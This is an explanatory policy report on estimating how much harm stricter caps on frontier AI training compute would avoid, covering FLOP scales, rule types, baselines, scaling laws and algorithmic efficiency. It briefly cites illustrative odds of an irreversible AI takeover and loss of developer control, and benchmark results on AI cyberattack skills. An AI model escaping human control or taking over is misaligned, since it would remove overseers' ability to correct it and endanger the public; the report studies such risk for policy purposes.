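# Estimating the harm avoided by stricter limits on frontier AI training compute

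## What a compute limit is and what counts as harm avoided

A compute limit, or cap, is a rule that forbids developers from using more than a stated amount of computation to train an AI model. The case for such a rule is that models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage, either because someone misuses them or because their developers lose control of them. A government considering a new or stricter limit would want to know how much harm it would prevent. Analysts have to estimate this amount because it is the difference in harm between a future with the rule and a future without it, and only one of those futures will happen.

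### Training compute and its scale

A developer trains a model by repeatedly running data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP is easily confused with operations per second, which measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's performance would then be the car's speed.

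An A100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, can perform 312 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that this comes to 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. OpenAI reported that GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which some 1,600 A100s could perform in a week at full speed. OpenAI has published no figure for GPT-4, released in 2023, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, which is more than a hundred times the figure for GPT-3. According to Heim and Koessler, training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010.

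### Four kinds of rule

Much of the debate in 2026 uses "pacing" for any deliberate slowing of AI development, and Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what the word would mean in practice. Rules about compute are easier to define. They come in four kinds, and "stricter" means something different for each.

A reporting threshold is an amount of compute above which a developer may still train a model but must report, test or take precautions. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP. Regulators can make a threshold stricter by lowering it, so that it covers more models, or by attaching heavier duties to the same amount of compute. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as an easy first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, but argue that compute is too crude a proxy for risk to determine by itself which safeguards a model needs.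 A reporting threshold avoids harm only if developers or regulators act on what they learn.

A cap on one run forbids any single training run that uses more than a stated amount of compute, and a lower amount makes the cap stricter. Its effect depends heavily on which compute is counted. Estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large, general body of data. The EU's law counts all the compute used to raise a model's capabilities before release, including later fine-tuning. According to Heim and Koessler, fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much compute as pre-training, yet improvements made after pre-training could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They recommend counting pre-training alone, which is reasonable when the threshold is a filter for choosing which models to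 examine more closely. Under a cap, though, a developer could stop pre-training just below the limit and recover much of the lost capability afterwards. The choice of what to count matters more now because developers have put far more compute into the later stages since the 1% figure was published in 2024.

A cap on yearly growth limits the factor by which the largest training run can grow each year, and a lower factor makes the rule stricter. Suppose that runs would otherwise grow fourfold a year and the rule allows a doubling. After one year the largest permitted run is half the size it would have been, and after three years it is an eighth. A hundredfold increase takes 3.3 years at the faster rate (log 100 ÷ log 4) and 6.6 years at the slower one. Such a rule therefore restricts runs only a little at first and more later. A fixed cap on the size of a run restricts them immediately, and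 more each year, because runs would otherwise have kept growing. Gains in algorithmic efficiency, meaning methods that reach the same capability with less compute, work against this effect.

A cap on hardware limits the chips a developer may own or the operations per second that one cluster of chips may perform. Because it limits the rate of computation and not the total, a developer can complete the same training run on a cluster half the size by taking twice as long. A stricter cap allows fewer chips or less performance per cluster. A hardware cap also restricts the use of AI, because companies run finished models for customers on the same kinds of chips. For a widely used system, running the model can take several orders of magnitude more compute in total than training it.

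Some recent proposals regulate how a company uses its total compute rather than the size of a training run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share used for research on more capable models, with 15% as the worked example, and moving the rest to serving customers and safety research.

### The proposals of November 2026

Such ideas were mostly absent from the AI industry's own plans until the autumn of 2026. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. On 30 November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines legislation based on five principles: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on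 the use of AI to build its own successors, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would be a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the next ones. For the fifth principle, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps. He rejects a halt to development as infeasible and undesirable.

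OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), on the same day. It calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. It suggests perplexity as the main yardstick. Perplexity measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, as A News explains. The proposal gives no numbers for any of the limits.

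Neither company has asked for a compute cap, but both accept that developers should sometimes hold back a model they could build. Estimating what that restraint would achieve requires the same calculation whether it comes from a compute cap or some other measure.

### Expected harm, avoided harm and the baseline

Expected harm over a stated period is the sum of the possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. Avoided harm is expected harm in the baseline minus expected harm under the stricter limit. The baseline is what would happen without the stricter limit, including the safeguards and laws that would exist anyway. If a country already has a cap and is considering a lower one, the baseline includes the old cap.

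An invented case shows how much this matters. In a given year, either someone uses an AI model to carry out an attack that kills 1,000 people, or nobody does. Without any safeguards, the chance of the attack would be 10%. Safeguards that developers and governments will maintain with or without the limit, such as filters on a model's answers and checks on who buys dangerous materials, reduce it to 4%. The limit removes three quarters of whatever chance remains.

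| How the analyst treats the existing safeguards | Chance without the limit | Chance with the limit | Expected deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts them in both futures | 4% | 1% | 30 |
| Leaves them out of both | 10% | 2.5% | 75 |
| Counts them only in the future with the limit | 10% | 1% | 90 |

The right answer is 30. An analyst who leaves out the safeguards estimates the limit's effect at two and a half times its real size, even though the limit removes the same share of the existing chance of harm in every row. The error in the last row is worse and probably easier to make, because the analyst compares a world with a full package of precautions to a world with none and credits the limit with the effect of the whole package.

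Today's safeguards may not last. Suppose there is a 70% chance that they stay in place and a 30% chance that they lapse entirely. The baseline chance of an attack is then 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 10% = 5.8%, and the limit avoids about 44 expected deaths. The risk of a lapse matters for AI because several relevant precautions are voluntary. Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in capabilities research, but Diario TI, a technology news site, reports that Amodei presents these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

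How low the baseline risk could go is disputed. Amodei holds that it depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, and that with the right choices they can make it "very small". If he is right and developers make those choices, a compute limit would avoid little harm. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development and favours slowing it, disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). In his view, making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. He gives more weight to Anthropic's 14-day wait than to its other voluntary step, a six-week delay to one pre-training run. In his group's model, keeping to the wait throughout the period in which AI speeds up AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the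 automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because researchers would keep improving their methods in the meantime and recover most of the lost time. These estimates are uncertain because the model rests on its builders' judgement about how AI research speeds itself up.

*How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, 2026) contains one of the few explicit comparisons of risk with and without regulation. In its example, assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if development runs at full speed and at around 40% under a regime that caps each company's risk. The group chose the numbers for illustration and says it is highly uncertain about the assumptions behind them. The difference is about 35 percentage points, but the regime reduces the risk by that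 much only if companies would otherwise go at full speed. It reduces the risk by less to the extent that their own caution, other laws or a chip shortage would slow them anyway.

A baseline also has to cover developers whom the limit does not bind, because the limit may still affect their progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans' lead. If so, an American limit would also slow some developers it does not bind. An analyst who assumed that their progress would continue at the same pace would understate the harm avoided, while leaving them out of the baseline would probably overstate it.

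### From the limit to lives and money

The rest of this report uses one example, with assumed figures, in which a government caps every new training run at one hundredth of the compute of today's largest run. Today's largest run is assumed to have used 10²⁷ FLOP, so the cap is 10²⁵. The 10²⁷ figure is about what Llama 3.1's training compute gives when extrapolated to the end of 2026 at fourfold growth a year. At full rated speed, the larger run would keep 100,000 A100 chips busy for a year, and the capped run 1,000. A factor of a hundred corresponds to 3.3 years of fourfold growth, so the largest permitted run would be about the size of the largest run in 2023. People would keep using the models developers have trained since then, because the cap covers only new runs.

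To get from this rule to an amount of avoided harm, an estimate has to fill in four links.

The first step is to estimate which capabilities developers' new models would lose if their training were limited to 10²⁵ FLOP. That depends on how closely dangerous abilities follow training compute, which is covered in "How well training compute predicts danger".

The next link is timing. A cap may delay a capability without preventing it, and developers the cap doesn't cover may reach that capability on the old schedule. Existing estimates suggest that the length of the delay is hard to guess just by looking at a rule. In Lifland's modelling, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that their 15% cap, starting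 in January 2027, would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year. Neither estimate is for a cap on the size of a training run, so neither applies to the illustration. The section "Harm prevented, delayed or moved elsewhere" covers this link.

The third link leads from timing to the probability and size of harm. A two-year delay in a given capability reduces harm only if fewer attacks or accidents happen during that time, or if society uses it to prepare. Misuse and loss of control need different models, which are covered in "Estimating harm from misuse, one type of attack at a time" and "Estimating the risk of losing control over time". "How uncertainty about AI harm compares with other hazards" then compares the inputs to this link with those for nuclear war, climate change and pandemics.

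Errors in the four links multiply. If an analyst knows each link only to within a factor of three, the final figure can be wrong by a factor of 81 when every error points in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the comparable range is a factor of nine either way.

The last link converts harm into money so that a government can compare it with costs. If preventing one death is assumed to be worth 10 million dollars, avoiding thirty expected deaths a year is worth 300 million dollars a year. "The benefits a limit gives up" covers those costs, "How harm estimates are used to choose a limit" covers how governments have used such figures, and "What the estimates can and cannot support" covers how far the figures can be relied on.

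## How well training compute predicts danger

Estimating the harm avoided by a compute limit requires knowing how danger increases with training compute, much as a dose-response curve shows how harm increases with the dose of a poison. In the illustration, the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP and today's largest run is assumed to use 10²⁷, which is two tenfold increases above the cap. The estimate therefore depends on how much danger each tenfold increase adds.

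Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which training compute correlates with a model's prediction error, prediction error with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. They consider compute a crude proxy for risk because none of these correlations is perfect. As a hypothetical example, if each correlation were 0.8 and the links were linear with independent errors, compute and risk would correlate at 0.8³, or about 0.51. Compute would then account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk between models.

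### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how wrong the predictions are. Across many models, loss falls smoothly as training compute rises. Researchers call this regularity a scaling law and often write it in a form like

L = E + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, E is the error that no amount of compute would remove, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from existing models. If α is 0.05 (an assumed value), ten times as much compute shrinks the removable part of the error by 11%, and a hundred times as much shrinks it by 21%. The 11% reduction is the same whether compute rises from 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP or from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶.

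Scaling laws are fitted to past models and may not hold for future ones. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, points out that the fits often rest on fewer than 100 data points, because each one requires paying to train a model.

### From prediction error to a dangerous skill

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and only a small part of that text involves the skills that worry governments. Many of those skills also require a long series of steps, and an attacker who gets nineteen of twenty right may still fail to break into a network. In the invented example below, a task has twenty steps, one mistake ruins it, and each tenfold increase in compute halves the chance of a mistake at each step.

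| Compute, relative to the smallest model | Chance of a mistake at each step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 12% |
| 100 | 5% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 1.25% | 78% |

The first tenfold increase adds 11 percentage points to the success rate and the second adds 24. A cap that cut training compute a hundredfold would prevent 97% of the successes if today's largest model is in the third row, but 54% if it is in the last row. An analyst therefore needs to know where today's models are on the curve as well as how steep the curve is.

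Researchers can fit such curves to real test results. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) uses the form

−log(pass rate) = E₀ + C₀ × C^(−α)

which the twenty-step task follows closely, with E₀ at zero and α at about 0.3. The pass rate is the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. With about 100 attempts, E₀ was effectively zero, which means that the fitted curve had no ceiling short of solving everything. This matters for misuse because an attacker can often try again. In the invented case, a model that succeeds 12% of the time would succeed at least once in twenty independent attempts with a probability above 90%.

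A curve fitted to one skill is little help in predicting how another will scale. According to Hooker, code generation has followed a fairly predictable curve across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have scaled erratically. Heim and Koessler mention tasks on which larger models did worse, though on some of these tasks performance improved again in even larger models. They also note that some sudden jumps in performance may result from all-or-nothing scoring.

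### The case for compute as a proxy

Heim and Koessler's main argument for using compute is that it tracks risk through the chain described above. They add that anyone with a model's specifications or records of hardware use can easily calculate it as a single number. A developer can estimate it before training starts, from the planned architecture and amount of data, which leaves time to protect the model against theft. Companies that rent out computing power can check it without seeing the developer's data or design. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler put the rental bill at about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for 10²⁶.

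The case for regulating by training compute also assumes that developers cannot easily lower compute without losing capability. With the same architecture and training algorithm, less compute means a weaker model. By contrast, a developer might be able to lower a model's score on a particular test without giving up much real ability.

Most of these premises show that compute is convenient to regulate, and they would hold even if compute had little to do with danger. The premise about lost capability is relevant to danger, but it assumes developers keep using the same methods, and a cap gives them a strong reason to change.

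*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) ranks three possible yardsticks by how close they are to risk. Estimates of risk itself are closest, followed by capabilities and then training compute. A rule based on risk estimates might state that the chance of criminals using a model to do a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. The order is roughly reversed for ease of measurement. The paper therefore proposes using compute to select models for scrutiny and capability tests to trigger safety measures, including a pause in development. Risk estimates are still too unreliable to decide individual cases, but they would help set the capability thresholds.

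In their view, compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead, but under a cap it would. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes the opposite position, proposing amounts of compute at which development would pause. It calls compute a "pragmatic, albeit indirect" proxy and argues that tests cannot cover every risk an advanced system might pose. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends thresholds more narrowly, arguing that compute and cost may be the "only tenable proxy" until governments have agencies that can evaluate AI systems well. That argument is strongest for registration duties, where a badly placed threshold does little harm. The same paper calls for careful cost-benefit analysis of rules that restrict what developers may do with their models, and a cap is more restrictive than most such rules.

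### Small models that outperform large ones

Hooker considers the relationship between compute and risk too uncertain and changeable to justify any fixed threshold. In one of her examples, the language model Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many parameters. In another, the best score on a public leaderboard among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) uses the same examples to argue that more compute does not guarantee more capability. The two sources are not independent evidence, because Cohere is an AI developer whose research lab Hooker led, and its paper relies heavily on her essay.

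The examples compare parameter counts, but training compute also depends on the amount of data, so a model with a tenth of the parameters and ten times the data uses about as much compute. Many of the small models that outperform larger ones are also newer and benefit from better methods. Such progress is a serious problem for a threshold that stays fixed for years, but it does not show that extra compute adds nothing among models trained at the same time with the same methods.

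Meta's Llama 3 family allows a fairer comparison. The blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, uses eight of the family's text models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, to derive an approximate relationship between pre-training compute and test performance. Meta released these models within eight months, so methods had little time to improve.

The critics have a stronger argument when they say that capability is not the same as risk. Hooker notes that two models may have used the same compute even though only one has had safety training. Heim and Koessler accept this, so they would use compute only as a filter. Some harms grow with scale but begin far below the cap. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and leak more memorised data, and Hooker finds both effects in models that used far less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

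### Capability added after pre-training

Developers can improve a model after pre-training by fine-tuning it on selected examples, connecting it to tools, prompting it better or letting it reason longer before it answers. The 5- to 20-fold gain mentioned earlier comes from research published in 2023, before reasoning models appeared. More recent studies measure how these methods affect cyber skills, mostly with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver exploits a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden string.

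*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) reports that a model with 32 billion parameters solved 31.9% of capture-the-flag security exercises after fine-tuning on only 486 recorded solutions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading commercial model from 2024, solved 37.2%. The type of training matters as well as the amount. In *Feyospace-v1* (2026), models developed from the same starting point had quite different scores, and additional training on coding helped some and harmed others.

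Users can also get better results from a finished model by using more compute each time they run it. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) found that more attempts and longer sessions raised success rates, with diminishing returns. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of one set of exercises with a spending limit of $0.80 and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to run a model usually reduces the training compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 100. That reduction is as large as the gap between the cap and today's largest training run in the illustration. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that such estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes.

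Using more compute to run a model to make up for less training is expensive, however. A developer pays for training once, but whoever runs the model pays for compute on every task, so a capped model that needs a hundred times as much compute to answer costs about a hundred times as much per task. An attacker who needs only one success might accept that, but running thousands of copies at once would take an enormous amount of hardware.

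Large models gain from these methods too. If a new method improves every model as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, the hundredfold gap in effective compute between the capped and uncapped models remains. But the gap matters less for a particular attack once both models are good enough for it, because the cap then prevents little of the harm.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a late 2024 article, suggests that regulators could also count the compute used to run a model or to train it further through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training by trial and error. Counting the later training would let a cap cover some of the compute it otherwise misses. Counting the compute used to run the model is harder, because the developer does not know how much that will be when training starts.

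### Narrow biological models

Some specialised models need far less compute than general-purpose ones. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which broadly favours regulating compute, lists low-compute specialised models with dangerous capabilities among the limits of that approach. Models of biological sequences, such as proteins and DNA, are the usual example. A 2023 US executive order set their reporting threshold at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of its general threshold.

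According to Hooker, at least one such model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded the 10²³ threshold about sixfold, and the models near or above that threshold do not appear much riskier than earlier ones. The worry about these models is plausible, but Hooker does not measure how dangerous they are, and the threshold has not separated safe models from dangerous ones.

Heim and Koessler reply that their case for compute concerns general-purpose models, and that other rules should deal with specialised ones. This is a reasonable way to divide the work between laws, but it limits what a cap can achieve. A model trained with 6 × 10²³ FLOP uses about a seventeenth of the compute that the illustrative cap allows, so the cap avoids none of the harm that such a model can do without help from a larger one.

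### GPT-5 and the break in the trend

When Transformer defended thresholds in 2024, it could say that frontier language models had consistently been those with the most training compute. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably broke that pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely used less compute for it than for GPT-4.5, its predecessor, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks trends in AI. If OpenAI had kept to its earlier rate of growth, pre-training GPT-5 would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

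Epoch AI attributes the break to a change in which stage of training gave the best return. Developers had typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for the later stages. New ways of training models to reason made the later stages much more productive and cut the pre-training needed for a given performance to roughly a tenth. For example, a developer could match a model that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to refine by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on refinement. Epoch AI calls the factor of ten a rough estimate from limited data. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken time that OpenAI, under pressure from competitors, probably did not have.

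Epoch AI expected the break to be temporary because the compute used in later stages of training was growing so fast that it would soon rival pre-training compute. Further progress would then require a larger total again, so in September 2025 Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. Larger pre-training runs still improved models, but OpenAI had found a way to improve them with less compute. Extrapolating from the Llama 3 models, tmychow found that GPT-4.5 performed at least as well as expected for a model with ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute.

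The episode still weakens the case that the cap would have a large effect. Epoch AI observes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. If GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as the outside estimate suggests, those models used less than 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or six times the illustrative cap of 10²⁵. Much of the progress in those years would probably have been possible under the cap. That progress was also fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises an April 2026 report that found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models.

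### The missing curve

There is no known fitted curve of a dangerous capability against training compute, whether for cyberattacks, biology or autonomous action, though one may exist, perhaps inside an AI company. The closest published estimates are for general tests. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) found that most models below 10²⁴ FLOP did little better than chance on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, they rose by about 17 points, with much more scatter.

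If those slopes continued up to 10²⁷ FLOP, the cap would lower a model's score by 24 points on the science questions and 34 on the mathematics. Neither number measures a change in danger. The slopes also exclude many of the best models, such as OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them.

In the CTF-Dojo results, fine-tuned models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters solved 18.9%, 25.7% and 31.9% of the cybersecurity exercises. If their developer pre-trained all three on the same amount of data, the largest used four times as much compute as the smallest, which implies a gain of roughly 22 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. Results for another fine-tuning method on the same model family imply a gain of about 17 points. A trend from three small models cannot support a forecast for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but it suggests that compute matters for these exercises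 even when the fine-tuning method is the same.

Existing data would be hard to turn into a proper curve, partly because compute figures are missing where they matter most. In a comment on its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI says they are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. Compute also rises with release date, as Epoch AI notes, and newer models have better methods. If compute grows fourfold a year, models with a tenfold difference in compute are about 1.7 years apart. If methods also improved threefold a year (an assumed rate), the newer model would have about 60 times as much effective compute, which adjusts for better methods. An analyst who attributed the whole difference between the models to raw compute would make the slope almost 80% too steep.

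Test scores can also misrepresent a model's ability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored zero in *Beyond Success Rate* because it refused all 117 attempts, so its score does not measure what it can do. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the same exercises, so they can measure little further improvement. In biology, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) plots models' hazardous knowledge against how often they refuse harmful requests and suggests that the two may be independent, but it does not plot either against compute.

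A usable curve would need a family of models that differ only in scale, with the same data sources and training methods. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) takes this approach to a safety property on a small scale, using Pythia, a family whose developers trained every size on the same 300 billion tokens, or pieces of text. It measures how much extra training it takes to cut an attack's success rate to 10%. The compute needed grew as model size to the power of 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. As a share of pre-training compute, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. If frontier models behaved the same way, some safeguards would need a smaller share of pre-training compute as models grew, and danger would rise more slowly than capability.

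To test how well training compute predicts dangerous skills, researchers would have to fine-tune models of every size with equal effort and remove their refusals under secure conditions. They would then have to test each model at several spending limits, on tasks that even the largest model often fails. They would also need trials with people to find out how much a higher score increases someone's chance of causing harm, and they would have to repeat the work as methods improve.

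At the prices Heim and Koessler used in 2024, training runs of 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP would cost less than 8 million dollars in total, while runs of 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP would total about 770 million. The illustrative cap would forbid those two larger runs, so evidence from above the cap would have to come from models trained before it took effect, or from developers outside its reach.

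## Harm prevented, delayed or moved elsewhere

A stricter limit can prevent harm, delay it or move it elsewhere. Delayed harm happens once developers reach the same capability with less compute. Harm that moves elsewhere, called leakage, still happens because it comes from developers whom the limit does not reach.

Counting delayed or moved harm as avoided makes a limit look much better than it is. In a hypothetical case without a cap, new models from certain developers lead to 1,000 expected deaths over the next five years. A cap stops these developers from releasing such models in that time, so an analyst who looks only at them credits it with saving 1,000 lives. But 300 of the deaths happen anyway, because attackers use foreign models. Another 500 happen in the following five years, after the capped developers have caught up. The cap prevents only the remaining 200, a fifth of the analyst's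 figure, because software companies and hospitals use the extra time to prepare. An analyst who allowed for foreign models but stopped counting after five years would get 700.

Postponing harm still has value. If a government discounts future deaths at an assumed 3% a year, postponing 500 deaths by five years is worth as much as preventing 69.

How much harm a delay prevents depends on the kind of harm. If a capability leads to 100 deaths a year for as long as it exists, a four-year delay prevents 400 deaths over any period that includes those four years. Other harms come in a burst that ends once defenders adapt, such as a wave of fraud that lasts until banks change their checks. A delay postpones such a burst without reducing it, unless the banks change their checks before it starts.

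### How long a cap delays a capability

A fixed cap delays capabilities without ruling them out, because algorithmic efficiency keeps improving. Let g be the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. In the illustration, a run at the cap of 10²⁵ FLOP matches today's largest run of 10²⁷ (both assumed figures) once efficiency has improved a hundredfold, which takes

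t = ln(100) ÷ ln(g)

years. That is 4.2 years if g is 3 and 1.1 years if g is 60.

The 4.2 years are how long the cap delays the next step, which a slightly larger training run would otherwise reach almost immediately. The cap does not delay any harm that today's largest model can do, because that model stays in use.

Later capabilities have to wait longer, because training compute would have kept growing without the cap. Suppose that it would have grown fivefold a year, somewhat faster than the fourfold growth Heim and Koessler reported. Effective compute would then grow by a factor of 5g a year in the baseline, but only by g under the cap. The level that developers would otherwise reach in T years arrives after

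[ln(100) + T × ln(5g)] ÷ ln(g)

years. With g at 3, the level otherwise due in one year arrives after about 6.7, a delay of 5.7 years. The table applies the same formula to other values of g, with all the assumptions of the illustration.

| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Years until a capped run matches today's largest | Delay to a level due in 1 year | Delay to a level due in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
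| 3 | 4.2 | 5.7 | 8.6 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

These figures assume that efficiency improves at the same rate every year and at every scale, and that the cap does not slow this improvement. They also assume that developers always train at the cap, that danger depends only on effective compute, and that nobody makes up for a smaller training run by using more compute to run the model. They further assume that the cap stays in place and that no developer outside it reaches the same level of effective compute first.

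### Why estimates of efficiency gains differ

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares the main estimates. The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model to language models released between 2012 and 2023 and considered only pre-training. Its 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 64. The figure of 6 comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which covers more recent models and some of the gains from later stages of training. A check in the same paper, based on finding models that matched earlier ones with less compute, gave a central estimate of 10, with individual results between 2 and 400.

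The figures of 16 and 60 both come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, the analysis selected the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through them to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. The median slope was 16-fold a year, and a mean of the same slopes with subjective weights was 57-fold, which the post rounds to 60.

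In the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, those slopes range from about twofold a year at one level to 30,000-fold at another. A critic argued in the comments that the result depended on two models built with an unusual amount of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When the author left them out, the weighted mean fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew that objection. The critic still considered the method unreliable, but forecast that the compute needed to match one recent model would fall about thirteenfold within a year. The author expects g to be 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

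Some of the disagreement is about what g should measure. MIRI measured catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute others need to reach a capability falls after someone has demonstrated it. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier, partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. According to Epoch AI, the small language model DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Estimates of this kind usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher.

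In the illustration, capped developers could use distillation to learn from the existing 10²⁷ FLOP model. But it would not take them past that model, since, as Epoch AI explains, distillation moves existing capabilities to smaller models without raising the maximum. An analyst might therefore use a fast rate up to today's level and a slower one beyond it. At 16-fold and then threefold a year, the level otherwise due in one year arrives after 4.1 years, a delay of 3.1 years. At threefold a year throughout, the delay is 5.7 years.

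Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from poor data. Compute figures for closed models are missing, and older benchmarks become too easy to compare models over long periods. The estimates also come out too high if developers tailor models to benchmarks. Epoch AI's article cites a critique by MIT economist Parker Whitfill, who argued that the growth rate in one of the statistical models could be up to nine times too high because the model doesn't account for differences between developers.

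*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, quotes three sources that agree on a three- to fourfold yearly gain, one of which is a guess by Amodei. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the wider set of estimates varies so much. The Epoch AI article gives a guess of a tenfold yearly gain, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The first delay in the illustration would be 6.6 years at the low end of that interval and 1.2 years at the high end.

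### Whether a cap slows research

Developers find better methods by running experiments, which also take compute. A cap might therefore slow the efficiency gains that make it less effective. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested this idea on 36 pre-training innovations used in the open models Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, from China. For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was.

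Many of the innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments behind the Transformer, the architecture used in today's language models, took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so one run at the illustrative cap would use as much compute as 250,000 such projects. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations, though some of these required a lot of hardware. A method called ZeRO, for example, used hardware capable of 50,000 trillion operations a second.

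Barnett then counted how many of the innovations researchers could still have developed under a cap on their total operations or on their hardware. Under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, they could still have developed about half. A limit of eight Nvidia H100 chips gave about the same result. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

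Published papers leave out failed experiments, so the count understates the compute researchers used. But it may overstate what they would need under a cap, because they would economise and could turn to innovations that need less compute. The data also exclude later stages of training and the secret methods of closed developers.

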